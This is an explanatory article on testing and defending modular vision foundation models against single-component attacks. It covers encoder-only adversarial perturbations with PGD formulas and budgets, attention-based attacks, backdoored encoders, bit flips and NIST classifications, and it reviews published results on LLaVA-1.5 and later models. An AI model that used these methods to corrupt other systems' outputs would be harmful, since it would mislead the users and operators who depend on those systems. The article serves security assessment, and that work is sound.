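# Attacks on Single Components of Modular Vision Foundation Models: How to Test for Them and Defend Against Them

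## What the components are and what an attack on one of them means

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Many foundation models in computer vision are modular, which means they are built from components. A component is a piece that has its own defined input and output and was trained separately or can be replaced separately. For example, one team trains a network that turns pictures into numbers, another trains a language model, and a third joins the two with a small network and publishes the result as a single product.

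An attack on a single component targets only one of those pieces. The attacker usually wants to spoil the model's final output, such as a caption, outline, picture or robot movement, so the attack is useful only if the damage reaches that output. The subject grew out of older work on image classifiers, in which researchers found that pixel changes too faint for a person to notice could make a network give wrong answers.

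### One photograph, four designs

LLaVA-1.5 is an open vision-language model, a model that answers written questions about images. Its vision encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. The encoder takes an image at 336 by 336 pixels and turns it into 576 lists of numbers, called patch tokens, one for each cell of a 24 by 24 grid (*Imp*, 2024). CLIP also produces a class token, which summarizes the whole image, but models of this family typically work from the patch tokens. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on this point in its attack on the encoder.

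The language model cannot read patch tokens directly, so a connector converts each one into a list of numbers of the same length as the lists that represent words. The original LLaVA used a single matrix, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) chose for its simplicity. For version 1.5, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and got better results. The language backbone, Vicuna, then receives the 576 converted tokens together with the words "What is on the table?" and writes its answer one token at a time. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the encoder in this design as frozen, meaning that training the assembled model did not change its weights, so anyone who downloads CLIP has the same encoder that LLaVA uses.

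When a user clicks on an object in a photograph, such as a mug, the Segment Anything Model returns a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) divides the model into a heavy image encoder, a light prompt encoder that turns the click into numbers, and a light mask decoder that combines the two encoders' outputs. The image encoder shrinks the photograph sixteenfold to a 64 by 64 grid, according to *Towards Segment Anything Model (SAM) for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023). It runs once per image, before any click, and the model reuses the stored grid for each click, which takes about 50 milliseconds in a web browser. If something disturbs the grid, the disturbance carries over to every later click. A click on the mug's handle might mean the handle or the whole mug, so the decoder returns several masks, each with an estimate of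 its quality.

Now suppose the user wants the mug painted blue. A latent diffusion model, the design behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, works mainly on a compressed version of the picture called a latent. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, tried several compression factors; at a factor of eight, a 512 by 512 photograph becomes a 64 by 64 latent. To edit the picture, the system adds random noise to the latent, and a denoiser removes the noise over many steps, guided by the instruction, which a separate text encoder has turned into numbers. Cross-attention lets each location in the latent draw on the parts of the text most relevant to it. A decoder then expands the finished latent back into pixels in one pass. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) puts the denoiser at about 860 million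 parameters and the text encoder at 123 million. Rombach and colleagues trained the image encoder and decoder once, as a pair, and reused them with many denoisers. When a user asks for a picture from text alone, generation starts from pure noise and doesn't use the image encoder, so an altered photograph is a threat only where the system accepts photographs.

The last system, OpenVLA, is a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm. It takes a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the mug" and returns seven numbers that specify how the arm's working end should move next. Two vision encoders process the same image, DINOv2 for spatial detail and SigLIP for meaning. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that each produces 256 patch tokens, which the model joins in pairs and passes through a connector to a Llama 2 language backbone. Because the backbone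 has no native way to express movement, *OpenVLA* (2024) divides the range of each of the seven numbers into 256 bins and represents the bins with the 256 least used tokens in the language model's vocabulary. The model can then predict movements as it would predict words, about six times a second on a single consumer graphics card. The paper also reports that the vision encoders had to be retrained for good performance, so they differ from the public versions, whereas LLaVA's encoder does not.

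### The model as a composition

All four fit one formula. If *x* is the image, then

$$\text{output} = h(g(e(x)))$$

where *e* is the encoder, *h* is whatever produces the final answer, and *g* is what stands between them.

| Design | *e* | *g* | *h* | What else enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP vision encoder | connector | language backbone | the question, at *h* |
| Segment Anything | image encoder | nothing | mask decoder | the click, through the prompt encoder, at *h* |
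| Latent diffusion, editing a photograph | encoder | denoiser, run many times | decoder | the text, through the text encoder, and random noise, at *g* |
| OpenVLA | DINOv2 and SigLIP side by side | connector | language backbone | the instruction, at *h* |

The formula omits the last column, which will matter because *h* can rely more on the question than on the picture. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) uses a notation with the same structure (encode each input, fuse, generate) but includes the other inputs.

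The formula separates three things that people call "attacking the encoder". In the first, the attacker leaves every component unchanged and alters the picture, so that the system computes *h(g(e(x + δ)))* for some small change *δ*. In the second, called a backdoor, the attacker replaces *e*, before anyone downloads it, with a version that behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in the image. The third is a fault in the running machine, where the correct encoder was delivered and the picture is clean, but one or more bits of the encoder's stored weights have flipped, either by accident or because someone caused it.

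These attacks differ in what access the attacker needs and how long the harm lasts. An altered image affects only the runs that process it. A backdoored encoder affects every product built on it until someone replaces it, and a flipped bit in the weights persists until the machine loads a fresh copy. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise classifies attacks by life-cycle stage, as well as by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Backdoors and flipped bits can affect every component, including those that don't process images directly.

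### How an attacker alters an image

The change *δ* is an adversarial perturbation, a pattern computed to make the model fail and usually too faint to notice. The attacker keeps it faint by limiting it to a perturbation budget, *ε*. In most work on this subject, the budget caps the change to any single pixel value (the L∞ norm). Other norms cap the overall size of the change or the number of pixels altered.

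The usual way to find *δ* is projected gradient descent. The attacker picks a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse, and starts from a little random noise. One pass forward and one pass back through the model give the gradient, which tells them for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. They nudge every pixel one small step in the harmful direction. Then they clip: any pixel that has strayed beyond the budget goes back to the edge of it. They repeat this tens or hundreds of times. Leaving aside the random start, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, write the update as

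$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L)\big)$$

with *α* the step size and *L* the loss. Mei and colleagues use steps of 1/255, a budget of 2/255 or 4/255 and 100 iterations. With the larger budget a pixel can get from zero to its limit in four steps, so most of the hundred go on changing course as the gradient changes.

The random start matters when the target is an encoder, because the loss is often the distance between *e(x + δ)* and *e(x)*. That distance is at its minimum when *δ* = 0, so the gradient is zero and an attack that started there would have no direction to move in.

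*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used the method in the inner loop of a training scheme to search for the worst perturbation, while the outer loop trained the network to withstand it. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) lists it among the benchmark tests of robustness. Because the method is a search, failing to find a successful attack does not prove that none exists.

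Budgets from different papers can be compared only in the same units. An ordinary image stores each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 4/255, or about 0.016 of the full range, lets a value of 120 change to anything from 116 to 124. Another paper may state its budget as 0.05, which looks smaller but is 12.75 steps, or about 13/255, more than three times as large. Some code scales pixels from −1 to 1, a range two units wide, so 0.05 in those units is only about 6/255. Budgets also tend to grow with the difficulty of the attack. Mei and colleagues use 8/255 when they carry a perturbation from one variant of CLIP to another, and 16/255 (about 0.063) between CLIP and other encoders.

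### What the attacker knows and wants

With white-box access, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients from the final answer back to the pixels. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. They must then either query the model repeatedly, which takes thousands of queries according to Xia and colleagues, or compute the perturbation on a model they do have and hope it transfers. Gray-box access lies in between and is the natural case for a modular model, where the attacker has one component, often because it is a public download, and knows nothing about the others. This is enough for an encoder-only attack, which is computed from the vision encoder alone. The attack doesn't require a question or a correct answer, so a single altered image can be used for every task.

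There is less evidence here than one would expect. Jain and colleagues tabulate 65 peer-reviewed works, of which 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 9 a mixture, and only 4 gray-box.

Authors also differ on what counts as a black-box attack. Xia and colleagues use the term for perturbations that they compute on the public Segment Anything encoder and use against models other people have fine-tuned from it. Someone else might fairly call this a gray-box attack, since the attacker has the weights from which the victim's encoder was fine-tuned. It is safer to check which weights the attacker had, and how much they differed from the victim's, than to rely on the label.

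In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong output and maximises the distance from the correct answer, as measured by the loss. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong output, such as "a revolver" for the mug, and minimises the distance to it. Both can be applied to a single component. The attacker either pushes *e(x + δ)* away from *e(x)* or pulls it towards the encoding of another picture. Targeted attacks are generally harder because fewer outputs count as success.

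### How to score the damage

Researchers usually score captions with CIDEr, which compares the model's caption with several human captions of the same image. It splits each caption into runs of one to four words. A run gets more weight the more often it appears in the caption and the less often it appears across the whole dataset, so "red mug" counts for more than "on a". For each run length, CIDEr takes the cosine similarity between the weights for the model's caption and those for each human caption, then averages the results over the human captions and the four lengths. Papers scale up this average, so the score is not a percentage and can exceed 100. LLaVA-1.5 scores above 115 on clean images in the tests by Mei and colleagues.

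The score for masks is intersection over union, which is the number of pixels that two masks share divided by the number in at least one of them. If the model's mask of the mug and the correct mask have 1,000 pixels each and share 800, the score is 800/1,200, or about 0.67. The mean of this score over a test set is mean intersection over union. Segment Anything also predicts this score for its own masks, but an evaluator should not accept the prediction in place of the measurement, because the same decoder produces both the masks and the prediction from the same possibly disturbed grid.

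Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack meets some condition, so its meaning depends on that condition. In one of their definitions, Xia and colleagues count an attack as successful when it moves the encoder's output by more than a set threshold. This is reasonable, but it measures a component-level effect, so the rate can be 100 per cent even when the final masks are perfect.

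Relative drop is the loss in score divided by the clean score. In one experiment by Mei and colleagues, average CIDEr fell from 104.8 to 5.8, a relative drop of 99.0/104.8, or 94.5 per cent. Relative drops are hard to compare between tasks, because a captioner's score can fall nearly to zero, whereas a model that answers balanced yes-or-no questions still gets half of them right by guessing. If that model's accuracy falls from 80 per cent to 50, the relative drop is only 37.5 per cent, even though the model is now no better than guessing.

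### When does a change in *e(x)* force a change in the output?

Suppose the attacker has found a perturbation *δ* of an image *x*, within a budget *ε*, for which *e(x + δ)* is far from *e(x)*. Must *h(g(e(x + δ)))* then differ from *h(g(e(x)))* enough to matter to someone relying on the system?

A large change in one component's output does not always change the model's final output. The connector might map two quite different encodings to nearly the same place. A language backbone can predict from the question alone that the object on a kitchen table is probably a mug. OpenVLA uses both DINOv2 and SigLIP, and a perturbation that ruins DINOv2's output may leave SigLIP's more or less intact. OpenVLA also rounds every movement to one of 256 bins, so a shift that stays inside a bin has no effect. Conversely, a very small change in an encoding may cause a later component to produce a different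 word.

"Force" is also a stronger word than most experiments can support. Mei and colleagues measure their attack on 500 randomly chosen images, which is good evidence about similar images. Showing that the output *must* change requires a lower bound on how much the later components' outputs change for a given change in the encoder's output, and any such bound will depend on what those components are.

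## Listing the components an attacker can reach

An assessment starts with an inventory of the model's components, because the assessor must know what they are before testing whether damage to one spreads to the final output. For each component, the assessor records where it came from, whether its weights are public and which other systems use it. They also record who can change its input, its stored file or its copy in memory, and what reads its output.

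"Where it came from" has to mean the exact version that is deployed. CLIP comes in several sizes and input resolutions, each with its own weights, and Mei and colleagues used a larger budget to transfer a perturbation from one variant to another. Operators also often quantize a model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn that a quantized model inherits the original's weaknesses and adds new ones. They cite work in which a language model looked harmless at full precision but became harmful once quantized, so an assessor who tests only the downloaded file may miss a fault in the deployed model.

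A "no" under "public weights" may not be permanent, because attackers can sometimes build a working imitation of a private model from its answers. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as more often a step towards stronger attacks than a goal in itself.

In a Rowhammer attack, one program disturbs memory cells that belong to another. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker needs only an unprivileged process on the machine that runs the model. If the model runs on a rented server that other customers share, those customers belong in the inventory.

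### LLaVA-1.5, row by row

| Component | Origin | Weights public? | Other users | Who can change its input | What reads its output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image preprocessor | code that resizes and rescales the picture | has no weights | other products built on CLIP | anyone who can supply a picture | vision encoder |
| Vision encoder | CLIP, from OpenAI, frozen | yes | many unrelated products | anyone who can supply a picture | connector |
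| Connector | the LLaVA team | yes, with LLaVA | models derived from LLaVA | nobody directly, but the picture's supplier can through the encoder | language backbone |
| Language backbone | Vicuna, which the LLaVA team trained further | yes, with LLaVA | other Vicuna products, with different weights | whoever writes the question, and the picture's supplier through the connector | the user, or a program that acts on the answer |

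The preprocessor counts as a component because someone can replace it separately, and whoever controls its code controls every image the encoder receives. It is easy to leave off the list because it isn't trained.

Each deployment needs its own definition of who can supply a picture. Few people can if staff photograph damaged goods with a company phone, while a product that fetches pictures from web pages accepts them from anyone who has a web page.

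The table has no column for the stored file because whether an attacker can reach it depends on how the operator installed the model. Some releases include all the weights, while others only name the encoder, and the loading code downloads it from a public repository. In that case, the repository's owner can change the encoder without changing anything LLaVA's developers published, unless the operator loads a fixed version and checks the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.

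Suppose an insurer takes LLaVA-1.5, trains the connector and language backbone further on its own claims data, and keeps the result private. The entries for those two components under "public weights" change from yes to no, but the encoder's stays yes because the insurer left CLIP frozen. An attacker who knows or guesses that the product uses CLIP can prepare an encoder-only attack without querying the product. If only a handful of encoders are popular, an attacker who doesn't know which one the product uses can prepare one picture for each.

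### One encoder, many products

Suppose several products share the encoder *e* and differ in everything after it. For product *i*,

$$\text{output}_i = h_i(g_i(e(x)))$$

One perturbation *δ* gives the same *e(x + δ)* in all the products, provided they preprocess the image the same way. The products can then differ only in how well *g* and *h* handle this output. Vassilev and colleagues point out more generally that a weakness in one foundation model can affect a wide range of applications and their users.

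Freezing the encoder preserves its weaknesses, because training the connector and language backbone on ordinary pictures does not change how the encoder responds to altered ones. Jain and colleagues describe encoders as inheriting weaknesses from their original training and passing misleading features on to the stage that combines picture and text. If developers retrain the encoder, as OpenVLA's developers did, the attacker no longer has the exact weights. Retraining may not remove the weakness, however, and Xia and colleagues designed their attack for encoders that have been retrained.

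Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, tested each altered picture against two products that use encodings from ImageBind, a public model that maps pictures, text and sound into one shared space. BindDiffusion turns an encoding into a new picture, and PandaGPT turns it into text. The attackers used Stable Diffusion to generate a picture from the phrase "A huge tiger", then altered 100 unrelated ImageNet photographs to move their ImageBind encodings towards that of the tiger picture. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, 93 per cent of the pictures from BindDiffusion counted as tigers and 79 per cent of the texts from PandaGPT contained the word "tiger". At 4/255 the figures were 76 and 72 per cent.

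The test for pictures was lenient because a classifier had to choose one of ten animals. Unaltered photographs scored zero on both measures, though, so the leniency can't explain much of the result. The use of a single target phrase is a more serious limit, since tigers may be an unusually easy target.

LLaVA's connector accepts any list of numbers of the right length, with no check like the one a web form uses to reject an email address without an @ sign. Adding a check for abnormal encodings might well not stop the attack in this experiment, because the altered photograph's encoding came to resemble that of a normal picture of a tiger. Dou and colleagues measured how closely the two encodings pointed in the same direction, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average rose from 0.42 without any perturbation to 0.92 at 8/255. Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating models as untrusted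 components and designing applications to limit the harm that attacker-controlled outputs can do. For a modular model, the same advice could apply to every output in the inventory.

### Attacking the attention of a shared backbone

*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) describes an attack that, unlike Dou and colleagues', needs no target. It only has to spoil an encoder's output, and the attacker doesn't need to know the task, the label or any accompanying text. The paper studies vision transformers, the type of network used in CLIP and DINOv2.

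A vision transformer repeatedly updates each token by mixing in information from the others. The mixing weights form an attention matrix, whose rows each add up to one. The attack compares the matrix for the clean picture with the matrix for the altered one in the last layer, and tries to reduce their overlap:

$$L_{atn} = \sum_{h} \frac{1}{(N-1)^2} \sum_{r,c \geq 2} A^{clean}_{h,r,c} \cdot A^{adv}_{h,r,c}$$

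Here *h* runs over the layer's parallel attention matrices (its "heads"), *N* is the number of tokens, and *r* and *c* start at 2 to leave out the class token. Suppose one patch originally gives three patches the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Without a perturbation, that row contributes 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 before scaling. If a perturbation reverses the weights to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the patch takes most of its information from the patch it originally weighted least, and the contribution falls to 0.18.

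A second loss measures the distance between the clean and altered encodings, and the attack rescales it at every step so that both losses carry equal weight. The published formula seems to have a sign error. It minimises the sum of the two losses, which would pull the encodings together, but the text describes pushing them apart. Putting a minus sign in front of the distance would correct this in a reimplementation.

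Silva and colleagues ran 250 steps per picture. The table gives a selection of their results beside those of attacks that had more information.

| Task and score | Model and data | Budget | Clean | Attacked | Better-informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, attack success | ViT-L/14, ImageNetV2 | 2/255 | n/a | 98.3% | 99.8%, knowing the labels |
| Finding a picture's caption, attack success | CLIP ViT-B/16, COCO | 2/255 | n/a | 99.8% | 99.9%, altering the text too |
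| Captioning, CIDEr | BLIP-2, COCO | 8/255 | 129.1 | 7.2 | 88.1, using the text too |
| Segmentation, mean intersection over union | DINOv2 ViT-B/14, ADE20K | 8/255 | 0.450 | 0.009 | 0.010, attacking the final output |
| Depth, root mean squared error | DINOv2 ViT-B/14, NYU-Depth v2 | 8/255 | 0.46 | 1.34 | 2.74, attacking the final output |

The attack worked almost as well without knowledge of the task, except on depth, where attacking the final output added about 2.6 times as much error. The captioning result matters most for someone assessing a model like LLaVA. BLIP-2 is a vision-language model with its own connector and language backbone, yet perturbations from a CLIP encoder alone reduced its caption score by about 94 per cent. The segmentation result carries over less well, because the component after DINOv2 was a single linear layer, which has little capacity to compensate for bad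 input.

Using only the attention loss reduced the captioning score to 7.9, while using only the encoding loss left it at 19.4. For classification on ViT-L/14, the encoding loss was more effective, with a success rate of 98.1 per cent compared with 83.5 per cent for the attention loss. Silva and colleagues attribute this to the role of position, since a caption or a mask depends on how parts of the picture relate to each other, whereas a class label depends more on the overall summary. A tester who runs only one of the two attacks could underestimate the risk for some tasks.

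The paper's broadest claim is that the same perturbation can disrupt every application of a backbone. The formula implies this for products that share an encoder, but the experiments didn't test one altered picture on all five tasks, which used different backbones, different datasets and two different budgets. Dou and colleagues come closer to showing it directly, though with only two products.

The attack was far less successful when the victim used a different encoder. With perturbations computed on CLIP ViT-B/16, the attack on caption retrieval succeeded 99.1 per cent of the time against that same encoder on Flickr30K. On the same data, it succeeded 2.4 per cent of the time against ALBEF, 5.5 per cent against TCL (both vision-language models with their own encoders) and 6.4 per cent against a version of CLIP built on a convolutional network. This gap is the main reason to record exact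 versions. An assessor can learn a great deal about a system's exposure to this attack from knowing which published weights it uses, but almost nothing from knowing only that it uses a vision transformer.

### Is modularity itself the weakness?

The classification results suggest that training models whole, instead of assembling them from components, would not be enough to protect them. The classifiers that Silva and colleagues attacked were single networks, with no connector or language backbone, yet projected gradient descent with access to the labels succeeded against at least 99.8 per cent of the pictures at a budget of only 2/255.

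Modularity changes what an attacker can access. It makes no difference to an attacker with white-box access whether the developers trained the parts together. If the weights are private, an attacker is limited to black-box attacks on a model trained as a whole. The insurer's product is also private, but anyone can download its most exposed component for free. The danger comes from reusing public weights unchanged, so a modular model whose developers trained every component privately would avoid much of it.

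Training the parts together isn't known to make them robust. Vassilev and colleagues report that combining several types of input does not seem to improve robustness when the model is trained only on clean data. They add that attacks on one type of input can succeed even when the other types still carry the right information.

A direct test would compare a model like LLaVA with one that has no separate vision encoder, such as Adept's Fuyu-8B (2023), in which a single linear layer feeds image patches straight into the language model. But the two differ in training data, language model, image resolution and accuracy on clean images, and any of these could explain a difference in robustness. An encoder-only attack also has no obvious target in Fuyu, so its failure there would be weak evidence that Fuyu resists an attacker who adapts. A fair comparison would train both designs from the same language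 model on the same data, then attack each with the strongest method for that design. Silva and colleagues didn't attempt this, so their results can't settle the question.

For closed frontier models, the inventory is likely to have gaps. In 2024, OpenAI described GPT-4o as one network trained end to end on text, images and audio. That description doesn't establish whether the layers that process images began as a separately trained encoder, and it may not apply to later models. Unless the developer has documented the architecture, an outside assessor should enter "unknown" and ask the developer about it. The most useful question is whether any image component started from public weights and, if so, how much later training changed them.

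### Where the NIST taxonomy places each route

Standard labels make a finished inventory easier to compare with others. The NIST taxonomy gives each class of attack an identifier and names the capability the attack requires. It has separate indexes for predictive AI, which classifies things or estimates values, and generative AI, which produces content.

| Route into LLaVA-1.5 | NIST class | Capability | Index |
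|---|---|---|---|
| Altered picture, computed from the encoder's weights | Evasion (NISTAML.022) | testing data control | predictive only |
| Altered picture, found by querying the product | Black-box evasion (NISTAML.025) | query access | predictive only |
| Encoder file that contains a backdoor | Supply-chain model poisoning (NISTAML.051) | model control | both |
| Backdoor that enters through training data | Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) | training data control, and later control of a picture that carries the trigger | both |
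| Bit flips in stored weights | none | none named | neither |

LLaVA doesn't fit the division neatly. It writes text, so it belongs under generative AI, but the generative index has no entry for evasion. The nearest capability there is "resource control", meaning control over documents or web pages that the model will read. Vassilev and colleagues connect it with hidden instructions, which a perturbation doesn't contain. But they also say that many attacks on predictive systems apply to generative ones, so it is reasonable to file an altered picture under NISTAML.022. Someone who reads only the generative index will miss that entry.

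Bit flips are a larger omission. The glossary defines Rowhammer as a way to learn secrets from memory and doesn't mention changing a model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues also leave attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. An assessor who only works through the identifiers would never ask who can disturb the machine's memory, so the inventory includes that question separately.

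The identifiers also don't specify which component is under attack. "NISTAML.051" could refer to a tampered vision encoder or a tampered language backbone, and the two need different tests. The simplest solution is to write the identifier in the component's row, along with the people who have the necessary access. The assessor should also note the edition. The March 2025 edition is current on the web page for Vassilev and colleagues. A June 2025 note there describes an error on the first page of the index, and the correction is to be listed for a future revision.

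## Testing the vision encoder and connector of a vision-language model

The vision encoder is the natural place to start testing a product like LLaVA-1.5 because it is the component most exposed to attackers. VEAttack, the encoder-only attack by Mei and colleagues, changes the patch tokens as much as possible within the perturbation budget.

The attack measures this change by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths. The similarity is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If an attack turns the token (3, 4) into (6, 8), the similarity is still 1, although the token has moved a distance of 5. If it turns (3, 4) into (4, −3), the similarity is 0. Projected gradient descent searches for

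$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \cos\big(e(x+\delta),\, e(x)\big)$$

where *e* gives the patch tokens.

The strength of an attack depends heavily on the measure it optimises. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, with a budget of 4/255, minimising cosine similarity brought the caption score (CIDEr) down to 7.1, while maximising Euclidean distance brought it down only to 39.6. Mei and colleagues suggest that the Euclidean version can concentrate the change in a few of each token's numbers, which the connector may largely ignore. A tester who used only Euclidean distance would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

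### What the mathematics guarantees

Altered tokens can only do harm if they still differ from the originals after the connector. Proposition 1 in the VEAttack paper covers a connector that is a single matrix *W*, as in the original LLaVA. If Δ*z* is the change in the patch tokens, then

$$\|\Delta z\, W\| \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta z\|$$

The double bars denote the size of a change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and σ_min is the matrix's smallest singular value, the smallest factor by which it stretches any direction.

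Suppose a token has only two numbers, and *W* doubles the first and halves the second. The singular values of *W* are then 2 and 0.5. It turns a change of (4, 0) into (8, 0) and a change of (0, 4) into (0, 2), and it can't make any change of length 4 shorter than 2. But if *W* replaced the second number with zero, its smallest singular value would be 0, and an attacker who changed only that number would have no effect on the output. LLaVA's connector turns 1,024 numbers per token into 4,096, so it can preserve changes in every direction. A matrix with fewer outputs than inputs would have to lose changes in some directions.

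Mei and colleagues report a smallest singular value of about 0.597 for the projection layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B. That number doesn't bound the whole connector, because the connector has two layers with a nonlinear function between them. Such functions tend to flatten negative numbers. For example, one that replaces every negative number with zero turns both −1 and −3 into 0, which erases the difference between them. The experiments do show that the change after the connector grows with the change before it, but this was measured on particular pictures and the proposition doesn't cover it.

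The proposition also doesn't show whether the answer changes, since the backbone may leave it the same. The inequality holds for any change in the tokens, including one caused by slightly brightening the photograph, so it can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. The tester still has to run the assembled model and read its output.

### Why the patch tokens make a better target

Earlier encoder attacks often targeted the class token, which LLaVA's connector doesn't use. Such an attack can affect LLaVA only if the altered pixels also change the patch tokens.

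Proposition 2 estimates how much gets through. It considers one attention layer and assumes that every token draws about equally on all the others. With *n* patches, a change of size 1 in the class token then goes with a change of at most about 3/*n* in each patch token. Sizes combine as the square root of the sum of squares, so the total over all the patches is at most

$$\sqrt{n}\cdot\frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{n}}$$

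For a CLIP encoder with 256 patches, the bound is 3/16, or about 0.19. An attack that moves the patch tokens directly by the same amount has a ratio of 1.

The argument is rougher than the formula suggests. Real encoders don't spread their attention evenly, and the proof extends the result to many layers by assuming that the change keeps its size on the way through. The 3 also comes from setting the size of one weight matrix to about 1, although Mei and colleagues measured 1.23 in the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B's encoder. With their own measurement the 3 becomes almost 4, and the bound for 256 patches rises to about 0.25. The case for patch tokens rests more on the experiment, which attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B with three versions of the same loss:

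| Tokens in the loss | Captions (CIDEr), 2/255 | Captions (CIDEr), 4/255 | Questions (VQAv2 accuracy), 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token only | 43.6 | 25.5 | 50.0 |
| Both | 22.0 | 10.5 | 42.0 |
| Patch tokens only | 10.8 | 7.1 | 38.4 |

Adding the class token to the loss made the attack weaker, presumably because part of the search went into changing an output that LLaVA does not use. A tester should therefore find out which outputs the connector uses and attack only those.

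### How far LLaVA-1.5 falls

LLaVA-1.5-7B's caption score on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, fell from a clean score of 115.5 to 7.1, a loss of 94 per cent. The score for the version with a 13-billion-parameter backbone fell from 119.2 to 6.5, so the larger language model gave no protection. Question-answering accuracy fell less. For the 7B model, it dropped from 74.5 to 38.4 (48 per cent) on VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photographs, and from 37.1 to 10.1 (73 per cent) on TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in the picture.

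Mei and colleagues link the smaller loss on VQAv2 to the backbone's attention. The average attention score for the words of the instruction was 0.47 when the backbone wrote answers and 0.35 when it wrote captions. For the image tokens, the scores were 0.08 and 0.10. This fits the idea that the question supplies part of the answer, although the difference for the image tokens is small and the comparison doesn't show causation.

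To judge how much an encoder-only test misses, the tester needs to compare it with an attack computed through the whole model. The next table makes this comparison for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The whole-model attack is APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. It had access to the complete model and the correct answers for one task at a time. OK-VQA is a set of questions about images that also require general knowledge.

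| Attack | COCO captions | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| APGD, computed for captions | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| APGD, computed for VQAv2 | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| APGD, computed for OK-VQA | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| Encoder only | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

The encoder-only attack used one altered picture for all three tasks and did more damage on each than APGD pictures computed for a different task. But on both sets of questions, APGD pictures computed for that set did more damage than the encoder-only attack. A stronger ensemble of whole-model attacks lowered caption scores to 3.1 and TextVQA accuracy to 0.0, compared with a TextVQA accuracy of 10.1 under the encoder-only attack. So the encoder-only result on question answering understates the damage that an attacker with the whole model can do.

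The encoder-only attack is much faster. Mei and colleagues put the full COCO test at 8.5 hours on one graphics card, against an estimated 25.5 hours for APGD and 41.9 for the ensemble. The eightfold saving over the ensemble that they highlight comes from a faster setting with half the steps and a budget of 8/255. At 4/255 the saving is about fivefold. Adding the backbone's internal states to the loss almost quadrupled the running time and made little difference to the damage. At 4/255, captions scored 7.3 instead of 7.1 on COCO, and 5.4 instead of 6.3 on a second dataset.

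The experiment's design has two weaknesses. The clean scores come from the full datasets and the attacked scores from 500 random pictures, so the two aren't based on the same set of images. This hardly matters when the score falls from 115.5 to 7.1, but it could if the effect were small. The main comparison also doesn't include random noise, so it doesn't show whether any noise of that strength would disrupt the model. Another experiment in the paper largely resolves this. Perturbations computed for the encoder in mPLUG-Owl2, a different vision-language model, cut that model's own caption score to 9.1 but left LLaVA-1.5-7B at 114.5, even though their budget of 16/255 was four times that of the main comparison.

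### Four later models

In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), from the defence and technology company Thales, ran a similar test on open models released after LLaVA-1.5. They altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs using only each model's vision encoder, in both untargeted and targeted attacks. For each targeted attack, they picked another photograph at random as the target, so the attack might have to make a dog in a meadow look like a bedside lamp to the model.

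| Model | Encoder's share of parameters | Untargeted success at 0.05 | Targeted success at 0.05 | at 0.10 | at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 93.7% | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 99.8% | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 99.8% | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% |

FastVLM's encoder makes up only 1.6 per cent of the model, yet disturbing it changed the description almost every time. Because the encoder is so small, the attack also takes little computation. For Qwen2.5-VL, Zini and colleagues needed about 100 seconds per picture using the encoder alone, while optimising through the whole model took more than 20 minutes and failed.

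These budgets range from about 13/255 to 51/255, which is large compared with the 4/255 used on LLaVA-1.5. The untargeted success rate was already close to its maximum at the smallest budget, so the study doesn't show how small a change would have been enough.

The measure of success is also open to question. Zini and colleagues used a small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, to judge whether the descriptions before and after the attack differed in meaning. They report no random-noise control, and they don't say how often the judge found a difference between two descriptions of the same unaltered picture. That rate can be high. In tests on a larger version of Qwen2.5-VL, another group generated two captions for each clean picture, and 24.8 per cent of the pairs fell below their similarity threshold. Their measure was different, so this figure can't simply be subtracted from the 93.7 per cent.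 A few of the successes may be ordinary variation, but it is very unlikely that most are.

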